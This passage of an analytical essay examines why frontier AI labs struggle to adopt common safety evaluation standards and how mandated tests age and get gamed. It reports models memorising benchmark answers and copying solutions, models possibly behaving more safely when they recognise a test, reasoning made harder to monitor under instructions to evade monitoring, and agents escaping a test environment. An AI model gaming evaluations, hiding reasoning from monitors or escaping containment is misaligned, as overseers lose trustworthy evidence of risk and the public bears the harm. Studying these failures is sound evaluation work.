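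The telephone case may understate what a common evaluation standard could achieve. GSM customers could call CDMA customers because the networks were connected. *Standardization versus Coverage in Wireless Telephone Networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2001) accordingly treats interconnection and infrastructure, as well as compatibility, as important to a mobile standard's success. By contrast, two labs' scores on different biology tests can't be compared unless someone works out how the tests relate.

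### What labs and evaluators have agreed so far

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* draws on interviews and workshops with safety experts at the Forum's member companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The brief gives only general advice on test procedure. It says evaluators should try several kinds of prompt, because small changes in wording can alter a score. They should test the complete system with its safeguards as well as the underlying model, and consider both ordinary users and attackers. They should also consider measuring marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what someone could already do with a web search, although the brief says absolute risk is sometimes more appropriate.

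Two labs could follow all this advice and still produce results that nobody can compare. One might report that its model gave good instructions for a dangerous task, and the other that its model's instructions were only slightly better than those a search engine finds. The advice is also so general that it would be hard to show a lab had ignored it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is much more precise, but covers only what a lab's report should contain. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and labs. Under this standard, a lab should state, among other things, which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, how many times it ran each test and which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It should also disclose how long it allowed to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about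 what they meant. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the lab can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

Such details can change how a reader understands a score. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it turned the multiple-choice questions of a published laboratory test into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. A reader who didn't know this might compare the result with scores on the original version. But the checklist doesn't assess the quality of the tests, so a lab could satisfy every item by reporting thoroughly on a poor test.

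The three lab reports that researchers have scored with the checklist all predate it, so it remains unclear how many labs comply. The standard's scope is also unsettled. McCaslin and colleagues call it version 1, offer only preliminary guidance on trials with people, and leave its extension to cybersecurity for later.

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. It covers the conditions under which they test models, so it is closest to a standard for procedure. Several evaluators have adopted it, but they can't get the 20 business days they often need unless the labs agree.

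Brundage and colleagues argue that evaluators are in a weak position because a lab that grants access to private information can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator who insists on 20 days may lose the work to one who accepts four. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms to stop labs from shopping for favourable auditors, but those terms would work only if most credible evaluators kept to them or if labs had to accept them.

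The fourth effort involves governments rather than companies. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes 2025 discussions among the members of the international network that later issued guidance for outside evaluators. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

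Members agreed that evaluators should decide in advance what they are trying to find out, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check transcripts for faults, and report uncertainty. Members also considered report templates useful, but people at the discussions could not agree on how flexible a template should be. A template that lets each evaluator leave out different details does little to make reports comparable. They also left open how to test complete systems and how much to disclose about dangerous abilities.

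The network's ten members include most of the governments that have built institutes for testing AI, so whatever they agree on could spread widely. But China is not a member, and labs don't have to follow the network's guidance.

In all four cases, people have agreed on general principles much more readily than on the details that would make two results comparable. The same has happened with ordinary capability tests, even when labs chose the same one. Several leading labs used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI reported results on 477 of them from o3-mini onwards, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for Claude 4. The tasks were public, and agreeing on which ones to run would presumably have taken little effort.

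### What stands in the way

Each lab has a commercial interest in the choice of test. Farrell and Simcoe observe that firms like to standardise the parts of a product where they have no special advantage and to stay free to differ where they do. A lab whose models work best in its own harness therefore has reason to resist using the same harness for every model. Labs want high scores on tests of general ability, but a low score on a test of dangerous ability may let a lab release a model with fewer safeguards, so it has reason to prefer a test of dangerous ability that its model fails.

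Even a lab that proposes an excellent test may struggle to persuade the others. Farrell and Simcoe point out that firms become more sceptical of a competitor's claims about its own design when quality is hard to measure. If several bodies offer rival standards, a lab can also join the friendliest body that outsiders still find credible, as companies do in a model by Lerner and Tirole that Farrell and Simcoe describe.

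If labs keep their biological and cyber tests private, they can't easily check whether a competitor has asked the agreed questions or tried hard to get good answers from its model. The Frontier Model Forum's brief suggests publishing some of the questions and hiding the rest, so that outside experts can judge a test without making all of it public. In March 2025 the Forum also announced a voluntary arrangement for its members to share information, but Felstead notes that very few details of how it works are public. A trusted institute could hold the secret material and confirm that each lab had followed the agreement. Labs could arrange that without a law, although they would have to give the institute much better access than outside evaluators usually get.

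Competition law is another obstacle. Felstead argues that fear of legal action may deter labs from working together on safety, even if that fear is unfounded. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to explain which kinds of cooperation the law allows. Until that year, the two federal competition agencies had joint guidelines recognising that cooperation between competitors could benefit consumers.

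The risk probably varies widely between the layers of a standard. Felstead's main concerns are agreements to limit output, fix prices, divide up markets or exchange commercially sensitive information. Shared terms and report formats involve little of this, but an agreement not to release any model above a certain score comes much closer to limiting output. Farrell and Simcoe mention that American law gives recognised standards bodies certain exemptions, so labs might reduce the risk by writing a common test through such a body, though they would then have to accept its slower procedures.

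The lack of enforcement may be the most serious problem, because it would remain even if the others were solved. Standards bodies rely on persuasion and on each member's wish to match the rest. That is enough when every lab prefers the common test once the others use it. It is not enough in the middle range of the two-lab game, where a common test raises the labs' combined payoff but one lab gains by returning to its own test. A voluntary body can expel that lab or criticise it publicly, but the lab may accept either in exchange for an earlier release.

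### Whether a few large labs can bargain

The frontier AI market has unusually few companies, which makes voluntary agreement more plausible than it would be among millions of telephone users. Six companies can meet, discuss what they want and trade concessions. For example, one might accept a rival's biology test in return for the use of its own cyber test. The companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so one that breaks an agreement may find it harder to reach another.

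This brings the labs closer to the full-information case in which Farrell and Saloner find no excess inertia. There is also some evidence of such cooperation in a 2025 pilot, cited by Felstead, in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to evaluate their models, despite being direct competitors and facing commercial and legal risks. But they used their own tests, and agreeing to evaluate each other's models is easier than agreeing on one method.

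Having only a few labs can also make agreement harder. In a committee that works by consensus, a single large lab can block an agreement, and there is no large group of other users to adopt the standard without it. A lab that is confident it will eventually win has reason to hold out. The stakes also rise as models become more valuable, and if labs behave like the internet companies Simcoe studied, they will find agreement harder in a few years than they do now.

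The Forum's members don't include every company that could build a dangerous model. A newcomer that skips an expensive common test could release its models sooner, which gives members a reason to weaken the test or abandon it. Governments, insurers and the public also have no part in the negotiations, so the labs will tend to ignore what these groups would gain from a common test.

The labs might also agree on a test that rarely detects danger. Such a test would save all six labs money, and none would have a reason to leave the agreement. Outsiders could then compare the labs' results easily, but every result would understate the risk.

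## Why a government might impose a standard that is not the best

If labs can't agree on a sound test, a government can choose one for them. But if the government knows of a better test than the one it plans to mandate, it should apparently mandate the better one, since labs' results would be just as comparable and more accurate.

### When the better test is the wrong one to mandate

One reply to this objection is that experts may disagree about which test is better. Suppose half of a government's advisers favour a set of virology questions, and half favour a trial in which novices do laboratory work with the model's help. If neither side has evidence that convinces the other, waiting for them to agree means going without a common test. The government can reasonably choose either, even though half of its advisers will think it chose the worse one.

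The benefits of coordination don't justify imposing a test that nearly everyone thinks is worse. To find out how much experts disagree, a government could ask them to rank the tests before they hear one another's views. It could also compare each test's scores with what people accomplish using the same models. If one test predicts this much better than the other, the government no longer has a reason to treat them as equals.

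A government might also choose a weaker test because some labs may be unable to run the better one properly, or inspectors may be unable to check that they did. Suppose the better test detects 90% of dangerous models when a lab runs it thoroughly but only 50% when a lab rushes it, and inspectors can't tell the difference. If half the labs rush, the test detects 70% on average. A simpler test that detects 80% and is easy to check would then detect more dangerous models. For this reason, a government might require question sets rather than trials with novices, which take far longer and are harder to repeat.

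The government could check this by having several teams, some of them small, run both tests on the same model. If their results on the better test are close to its designers' results, this reply fails. Even if the results vary widely, a public institute with enough staff might be able to run the better test on every lab's models.

A final reason to mandate a weaker test is that switching to a better one may cost more than the improvement is worth. Suppose five of six labs already use the weaker test and the sixth uses the better one. Each lab that switches has to retrain its staff and retest its old models, which costs 4 units. Mandating the weaker test therefore costs 4 units, while mandating the better one costs 20. If the better test is worth 1 unit more per lab each year, the six labs gain 6 units a year and recover the extra 16 in about two years and eight months. Mandating the better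 test is worthwhile only if it will stay useful for longer than that.

The relevant evidence is how much labs spent when they last changed a test and how long earlier tests remained useful. The case for imposing a weaker test is strongest when most labs already use it. If all six labs use different tests, five must switch whichever of these the government picks.

According to all three replies, the most accurate test may not be the best one to require. They don't justify requiring a test that is still worse than another after the government has counted the costs of running, checking and adopting each. But governments make mistakes, and a lab may be sure that the law requires the wrong test. Legal philosophers have asked why anyone should follow a rule they are sure is wrong, and one of their main answers is based on coordination.

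### The coordination argument

Applied to evaluation standards, the argument has four premises:

1. Everyone would gain if all labs used one standard, and more than one standard would do.
2. Labs disagree about which to use and won't settle the matter themselves in time.
3. A law can make one standard stand out, so that each lab expects the others to use it.
4. A lab that expects this has better reason to use that standard than the one it would have chosen.

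If all four are true, each lab has a reason to follow the law even if it thinks the government should have chosen differently.

*The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory* (Finnis, 1985) illustrates the first two premises with a polluted river. A community could keep the river pure, let everyone use it as a sewer, charge for dumping waste, or allow a limited amount of dumping. Suppose a quarter of the people favour each policy. If each group acts on its own preference, the river will be neither clean nor a source of fees. Finnis argues that a group can coordinate only by unanimity or by authority, and that people who disagree this much need authority.

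In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron describes politics as arising when people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. On his view, a law deserves some respect because it settles the matter for people who still disagree, through a procedure that gives each of them a say. An evaluation standard written mainly by the largest labs would deserve less of this respect from a newcomer that had no part in writing it.

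The third premise draws on the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which analyses how people coordinate without explicit agreement. McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, adapts one of Lewis's examples. Two shoppers lose each other in a department store and can't communicate. They could meet at the entrance on any of three floors, and neither cares which. Each wants to go where the other will go, but that depends on where the other expects them to go, and so on without end. Lewis's solution is common knowledge, meaning that everyone believes something, believes that everyone else believes it, and so on. McAdams thinks people can coordinate with much less.

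The economist Thomas Schelling found that people often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. When he asked people to choose heads or tails and try to match a partner, 86% chose heads. A message from someone else can also create a focal point. In an experiment McAdams describes, pairs of players tried to choose the same one of three equally good options. They succeeded 40% of the time without help and 98% of the time when the experimenters suggested an option.

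Laws can work in the same way. McAdams argues that if drivers have no custom about which side of the road to use, a government can create one by announcing "drive on the left", even if it never punishes anyone. Each driver expects the others to comply and so has good reason to comply too. Laws suit this role because they are usually better publicised than private advice. They may also stand out when private advice conflicts. If religious leaders recommend three different units of measurement and the state recommends one, people may settle on the state's choice without thinking it wiser.

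The state loses this advantage if several governments give conflicting instructions. In McAdams's example, a lone religious leader might then stand out instead. If American, European and British laws each specified a different biology test, a joint recommendation from the international network of AI institutes might guide labs better than any of the three laws.

A focal point can help even when people want different things. Suppose two people each get a payoff of 2 from meeting at their own favourite place, 1 from meeting at the other's, and 0 from missing each other. If neither place stands out, they may both choose partly at random, and McAdams calculates that each then gets an average of 2/3. If a newspaper they both read mentions one of the places, they can both go there, and even the person who prefers the other place gets 1.

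*Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) reports an experiment with a game in which each player wants to be aggressive while the other gives way, but both lose if neither gives way. Messages that pointed to one outcome made it more likely, even when players could see that the message was chosen at random. A message from a person had a stronger effect than a random one only when the experimenters had chosen that person on merit. A regulator may therefore be able to coordinate labs without being an expert, though a reputation for competence should help.

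### Whether labs need an authority or only a signal

These experiments support the third premise, but they also suggest an objection. If an announcement is enough, people may not need to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* cites the legal philosopher Leslie Green's point that law can solve some cooperation problems just by giving people information or changing their incentives. Neither requires them to defer to the law's judgement.

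In the two-lab game, a law that names Lab 1's test but carries no penalties is enough to get Lab 2 to comply only if the value of matching, m, is at least 2. If m is 1.5, Lab 2 still gains 0.5 by refusing, even if it is certain what Lab 1 will do.

A signal may also be weaker outside the laboratory. *The Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, a later book chapter, cites an article by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) whose title says that even tiny differences in payoffs may cause large coordination failures. AI labs' payoffs from a common test could easily differ by more. A signal's effect also depends on local habits. The New Rambler's *Compliance on the Cheap* reports that most drivers in the reviewer's home town in India treat a stop sign as only a suggestion.

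Finnis thinks the simple meeting game is a poor model of law for a related reason. Citing Green's *Law, Co-ordination, and the Common Good* (1983), he says that nobody in that game has any motive to depart from a solution once everyone expects it. In real disputes, some people would rather have no common solution than the one on offer. A farmer who discharges waste into the river may lose more from a clean-up than he gains, and may sincerely think it bad for the country, so announcing the solution gives him no reason to comply.

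Green's point about incentives still applies. A fine above 0.5 would keep Lab 2 on the common test when m is 1.5, whatever the lab thought of the rule. Outsiders could also impose the penalty. *What is Law?* models a society with no central enforcement, in which people deter wrongdoing by punishing it together. They can do this if an institution gives them a common way to classify behaviour as wrongful. Similarly, if the law gave insurers and large customers a common test to look for, they might refuse to deal with a lab that skipped it.

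But fines and boycotts work only on what others can see. Outsiders can't easily tell how hard a lab tried to get the best performance from its model, so a lab that complies only to avoid a fine has little reason to try. A signal and a penalty are therefore not enough to secure honest effort, which also depends on whether the lab's staff accept the standard as binding.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objects that even this kind of commitment needn't come from law. According to Finnis, Raz grants that people can have a duty to help keep a river clean, but holds that the duty comes from the practice of cooperation, whether a law or a campaign started that practice or it arose unplanned. By the same reasoning, if five labs already used SecureBio's virology test, a sixth would have a reason to join them before any law required it.

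Finnis answers that the law gives the farmer a reason to comply that a campaign can't. The same legal system protects his farm, makes his customers pay and supports his prices. The farmer expects others to obey when his side wins a vote, so in fairness he should obey when it loses. A lab is in much the same position, since it relies on courts to enforce its contracts and protect its trade secrets.

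Fairness is a good answer to a lab that thinks the mandated test is a waste of money, because it can require the lab to bear a cost for a system that benefits it. It is a much weaker answer to a lab that thinks the test will pass a dangerous model, because the public would bear most of the harm.

### When the lab knows more than the government

Raz's test for authority bears on the fourth premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person should normally accept an authority if doing so helps them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than their own judgement would. For example, a patient does better by following a good doctor than by second-guessing each prescription. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz calls his account the service conception because an authority earns its position by serving the people it directs.

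A government's expertise may not justify imposing its standard on expert labs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an official who knows better than most people how to preserve salmon fisheries, although some scientists may know as well or better. A frontier lab is like those scientists. It built the model, has probably studied it for months, and may have a better evaluation than the one the law requires.

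Following an authority can make sense even for people who would have chosen another scheme, if the authority makes valuable cooperation possible. Suppose a lab's own test detects 90% of dangerous models, and the mandated test detects 80%. If the lab is deciding whether its own model is safe to release, it should trust its own test. But if it wants rivals to stop work on similar models, its own test may be less useful. Rivals might act on an alarm from that test half the time, but on an alarm from the mandated test nine times out of ten. The lab's own test would then lead to joint action on 45% of dangerous models (0.9 × 0.5), and the mandated test on 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

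The same lab can therefore have good reason to follow the standard when communicating with others and to rely on its own judgement when deciding about its own model. Raz's test allows this split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, as revised in 2022, describes a similar position, that people should obey without question in some areas and judge the merits for themselves in others.

The revised entry lists Waldron among several philosophers who criticise Raz's test for overlooking whether the authority's decision procedure was fair and democratic. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the test doesn't capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. If these critics are right, a lab may owe the legislature's decision some deference even when the lab knows better. But a legislature can follow a fair procedure and still be wrong about facts,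 such as what a model can do.

### Roads, units and a test that misses the danger

The coordination argument works best for choosing which side of the road to drive on. In McAdams's version, two drivers each lose 20 if they choose different sides and nothing if they choose the same one. Left and right are equally good, so the government can't choose the wrong side. A driver who would have preferred the other side has no reason to use it once everyone else has settled on this one.

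The quality of a unit of measurement matters a little. Suppose a clumsy unit costs each user $1 a year in extra arithmetic, while a mixture of units costs each user $5 in conversion and mistakes. A user who prefers the better unit should still use the clumsy one if everyone else does. A government that imposed the clumsy unit should have chosen the better one, unless switching cost too much, but its mistake costs each user only $1 a year. Report formats are probably similar, since one template may be only slightly clearer than another.

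A danger test is different. Suppose six labs share a biology test that measures only how well a model explains failed experiments. A new generation of models is no better at this but has become dangerously good at helping novices with an earlier stage of the work. All six labs report that their models are below the threshold, so their reports agree but don't reveal the danger.

Driving on the left becomes safe when other people do it, but using the same test as other labs doesn't make a model safe. The labs' agreement doesn't affect whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Using a common test can make it easier to compare the risks that the test detects, but it can't make up for a risk that the test misses.

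This affects the inequality for six labs, in which the value of a match and the quality of the test were separate quantities. In the example with groups of 3, 2 and 1, the mandate added 11 matches and caused a loss of 18. If each match is worth 2, the gain is 22 and the mandate is worthwhile. If the test misses half of the danger, so that each match is worth only 1, the gain falls to 11 and the mandate is no longer worthwhile. A wider quality gap would also increase the loss.

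Every test misses something, so a blind spot doesn't automatically rule out a mandate. If the law stops a lab from using its own test, and that test would have found a danger that the mandated test misses, the law has caused the failure to detect it. If none of the labs' own tests would have found the danger, the mandate hasn't made detection worse, although it may make people more confident than they should be.

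### What a lab should do if it thinks the test is unsafe

A lab may come to believe that the mandated test passes dangerous models. Under an additive standard, it can obey the law and still act on that belief. It should run both the mandated test and its own, report both results, and act on the more worrying one. The law requires the lab to test a model but not to release it, so the lab can withhold a model that passes the mandated test. The main drawback is the extra work of running a test the lab doesn't trust.

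Under an exclusive standard, the lab's choices depend on what the law excludes. If the law only bars other tests from counting as official evidence, the lab can still test privately and hold its model back. But its rivals may pass the official test and release similar models, and the lab's warning will have no official weight. The lab should then give its evidence to the regulator and publish as much as it safely can.

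An exclusive standard could go further and forbid labs to run other tests. A lab worried about its model could still obey the law by withholding it, but it couldn't gather evidence that its fears were justified. Breaking the rule by running an extra test might then be defensible. The lab would still have run the official test, so other labs and governments could compare its result with everyone else's.

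The coordination argument therefore supports requiring labs to use the common test much more strongly than it supports banning other tests. The best coordination argument for a ban is that conflicting results might confuse readers. That may justify a rule about which result labs must report first, but it is a poor reason to stop them from using other tests to look for dangers.

A lab may also believe that the mandated test is too strict and flags safe models as dangerous. The lab might be right, but it has a financial interest in thinking so. The revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a view on which obligations create a presumption against acting on competing reasons, which strong enough evidence can rebut. A bad result on the common test could work this way, standing until the lab had convinced the regulator, not just itself, that it was wrong.

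Running the test might be dangerous. A law might require a hacking test in an environment that a model could escape. OpenAI's agents escaped from such an environment in July. An additive standard doesn't help, because the lab still has to run the official test. The lab should ask the regulator to suspend or change the procedure, and it shouldn't run the test while it waits.

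## How mandated tests become outdated and gamed

A test that was good enough when a government chose it may not stay good enough. Models improve, labs learn what the test contains, and researchers design better ones. If the law stays the same, the gap in quality between the required test and the best available ones grows.

### How long a fixed rule stays worthwhile

Suppose that having all labs use one test is worth 5 a year, and that the mandated test starts out 2 a year worse than the tests labs would otherwise use. The gap then grows steadily by 3 a year. After t years:

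yearly surplus = 5 − (2 + 3t) = 3 − 3t

accumulated surplus = 3t − 1.5t²

The yearly surplus starts at 3 and falls to zero after one year, when the gap reaches 5. The accumulated surplus peaks then at 1.5 and returns to zero after two years, so a government that keeps the test longer than that would have done better never to impose it.

The result depends mostly on how fast the gap grows.

| Growth of the gap each year | Yearly surplus ends after | Accumulated surplus ends after |
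|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 6 years |
| 0.3 | 10 years | 20 years |

These numbers are invented, but regulators can easily take longer than two years to replace a test. In the European Union, carmakers measure a new model's fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions in an official laboratory test. By 2001 cars were already emitting more on the road than in the test, and the gap grew for years. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, carmakers did not have to use a replacement test for new models until September 2017. They could still register cars approved under the old test until the end of August 2018. The changeover alone took about a year, which is about how long the mandate in the first row produces a yearly surplus.

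One slow replacement doesn't show how long regulators usually take. But standards bodies aren't obviously faster, because their committees tend to slow down as the commercial stakes rise.

### How quickly AI tests have expired

FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch released it in November 2024 and added a harder tier, Tier 4, in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, each spending weeks on a piece of research and turning it into a question whose answer a computer could check. Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

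When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3% a few days later. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated 14 months after launching it.

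The two scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, in June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If correct answers to those 19 problems could not have earned credit, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the original version. Some of the rise is therefore probably due to the corrections, but the models had also improved a great deal. GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, had already scored 38% on the uncorrected problems.

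Programming tests have also become outdated. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 existing tasks and keeping 500. It stopped reporting scores on the test 18 months later and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI had audited 138 of the tasks, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the tasks seriously flawed. In 35.5%, the automatic checks required details that weren't in the instructions, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the checks tested for features the model hadn't been asked to build. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set because OpenAI audited only tasks its model often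 failed, but the flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the set.

The company also used GPT-5 to probe three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized test material. For some tasks, each could reproduce the original programmer's solution or exact details of the problem. The training data for all three evidently included part of the test.

OpenAI recommended that labs use SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation that July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, this time of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*,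 a LessWrong post, reports one person's audit of the full set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

Yet the best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the agents' count, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would have scored 72.6%, so the best model must have passed some broken tasks. Some broken tasks had checks lax enough to pass incomplete work. Models may also have known the answers in advance. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

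A law that followed OpenAI's advice in February would have required a test that OpenAI itself rejected about five months later.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a formal account of why fixed tests wear out. A model's score equals its true quality, plus any systematic bias, plus random error divided by the test's validity, B. If B falls by half, the variance of the random part quadruples. B is a weighted sum of what each question contributes:

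contribution of a question = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because a question that every model gets right or every model gets wrong doesn't reveal differences between them. The number z, between 0 and 1, measures how far the question has leaked into training data or become predictable in some other way. As c rises, the easy questions stop revealing differences, and only experts near the limit of human ability can write replacements. Esposito and Zhang expect each new round of questions to cost more than the last. They also expect private test makers to spend too little on replacements, since most of the benefit goes to others.

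### Whether danger tests and report formats age as fast

FrontierMath and SWE-bench measure general ability, and people mostly use them to rank the best models. A danger test may only need to show whether a model exceeds a certain level of danger, so its most useful questions are those near that level, however capable the best models are. If every new model scores 100%, the test can no longer rank them, but it still correctly flags them all as dangerous. It becomes useless only when the regulator needs to distinguish one dangerous level from a higher one, as OpenAI does with its High and Critical levels.

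Faulty questions may do more harm in a test for dangerous capabilities than in a ranking. Suppose a model is classified as dangerous if it scores at least 80%, but correct answers to 30% of the questions are marked wrong. Even a model that answers every question correctly would score only 70%, so the test could never classify a model as dangerous.

Leaked questions, by contrast, tend to cause false alarms, because a model that remembers the answers looks more capable than it is. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, the public set of known browser flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on a replacement test built from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% on ExploitBench to 39.0% on the new test, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may simply be harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much the models had remembered. But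 a regulator who saw only the old scores would have thought the two models were much closer in ability than the new scores suggest.

Report formats should last much longer. However capable a model is, readers need to know how many times a lab ran a test and which safeguards were active. New technology will sometimes require a new question. For example, a format written a few years ago might not have included a question about whether the harness preserved a model's hidden reasoning between requests, which made a large difference to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. Adding that question wouldn't invalidate earlier answers. Report formats are therefore probably closer to the bottom row of the table above, and test content is closer to the top.

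### When the score has legal consequences

None of the examples so far required anyone to act in bad faith. But if a score decides whether a company may sell its product, the company has a reason to raise the score in the cheapest way, which may not be to improve the product.

The European Union, for example, bases its carbon dioxide targets for cars on official laboratory values. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers that imitate the resistance it would meet on a road. ICCT's *Real-world fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of new passenger cars in Europe* (2016) attributes the gap between laboratory and road results to several causes, including how carmakers determine that resistance and how they carry out the test. A carmaker that arrives at a lower resistance figure gets a lower official emission value without building a cleaner car.

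The table shows how much more carbon dioxide cars emitted on the road than in the official test. Wheels Within Wales' *Mileage gap widens between test and true figures* reports the ICCT's figures for Europe. The figures for Germany come from ICCT and ICCT (2024).

| Cars | Official test | Extra emissions on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, 2001 | Old | 9% |
| Europe, 2016 | Old | 42% |
| Germany, 2018 | Old | 33% |
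| Germany, 2018 | New | 8% |
| Germany, 2022 | New | 14.1% |

Some of the gap has causes other than gaming. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the research, confirms that driving style, traffic and a car's equipment strongly affect its emissions. But ordinary driving would have had to change enormously to explain why the gap more than quadrupled in 15 years.

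Some carmakers went further and cheated with defeat devices, software that recognised the laboratory test and reduced emissions while it ran. The cheating came to light in 2015. The best-known devices hid nitrogen oxides, so they don't explain the gap in carbon dioxide. Clean Energy Wire (2024) reports that the old test largely failed to catch carmakers who understated emissions, and that it was replaced after the scandal. That order doesn't prove that the scandal caused the change.

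The new test brought official values much closer to reality, but the gap soon began to grow again. Between 2018 and 2022, official emissions in Germany fell by about 7.3%, while emissions on the road fell by only 2.3%. In 2016, the ICCT had projected that the gap under the new test would be about 23% in 2020 and 31% in 2025. The German gap has been smaller, but Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports that the European Commission found larger gaps of 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesel cars registered in 2021.

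An AI lab facing a mandatory danger test would want a low score, as the carmakers did. It could train its model to refuse the kinds of question in the test, or to answer them badly, while the underlying ability remained available to someone who asked in another way. This might happen even if the lab didn't intend it, because staff who adjust the model until it passes may select the version that does best on the test, even if another version is safer.

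A model might also recognise a test and behave more safely during it than afterwards, which would resemble a defeat device even though nobody had installed one. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI first noticed that GPT-5.2 had prior knowledge of SWE-bench Verified partly because the model mentioned in its reasoning when a programming feature had been introduced, which wasn't in the task. That check may be getting weaker. In tests that told models to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, though it thinks Astra still struggles to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

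### Keeping the questions secret

Labs can't train on test questions they don't know. But Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the American government should publish a set of standard tests alongside its classified ones. Taylor is a physicist who set up the government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company. In response to the objection that publishing a test helps people evade it, Taylor notes that the cryptographic methods protecting federal computer systems are public, and that people trust them because anyone can examine them.

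The comparison is useful, but it supports only part of his proposal. A good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, because the key remains secret. In a danger test, the procedure is like the cipher and the questions are like the key. That fits Esposito and Zhang's recommendation to keep the procedures open and draw the questions from a protected pool that the test's managers keep replacing.

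Some test questions can safely be public for a while. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test of 68 mathematics problems that nobody had solved when Epoch chose them, so no model could have learned the answers. Astra solved 2 of them. A computer can check a proof of an unsolved problem, but a biology question usually needs a known answer before anyone can mark it.

Keeping test questions secret makes errors harder to find. The LessWrong audit was possible because outsiders could read the tasks. With secret questions, a government would have to pay for independent reviewers, and FrontierMath shows how many errors can remain in a private set written by experts. Questions are also hard to keep secret from a lab that runs the model on its own computers and can record what an evaluator sends to the model.

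A common precaution is to let labs see some questions and hold back the rest. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, while Epoch AI held back 20. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern. But Epoch found that even this difference of 30 percentage points was not statistically significant, so a held-back set of 20 questions could easily miss moderate cheating. Keeping a question secret also doesn't rule out published shortcuts. The model appeared to have solved one problem by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

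### Scheduled revisions and expiry dates

Replacing questions regularly limits both ageing and gaming, but it makes a new model's score harder to compare with an old one's. A regulator can reduce this problem by running older models on the new questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows how much work even small changes create. When Epoch raised tenfold the limit on how much text a model could process, it had to rerun a selection of recent models. When it corrected the wording of a single problem, it reran that problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Labs may have withdrawn some older models by the time a regulator needs to rerun them, which would leave a permanent break in the record.

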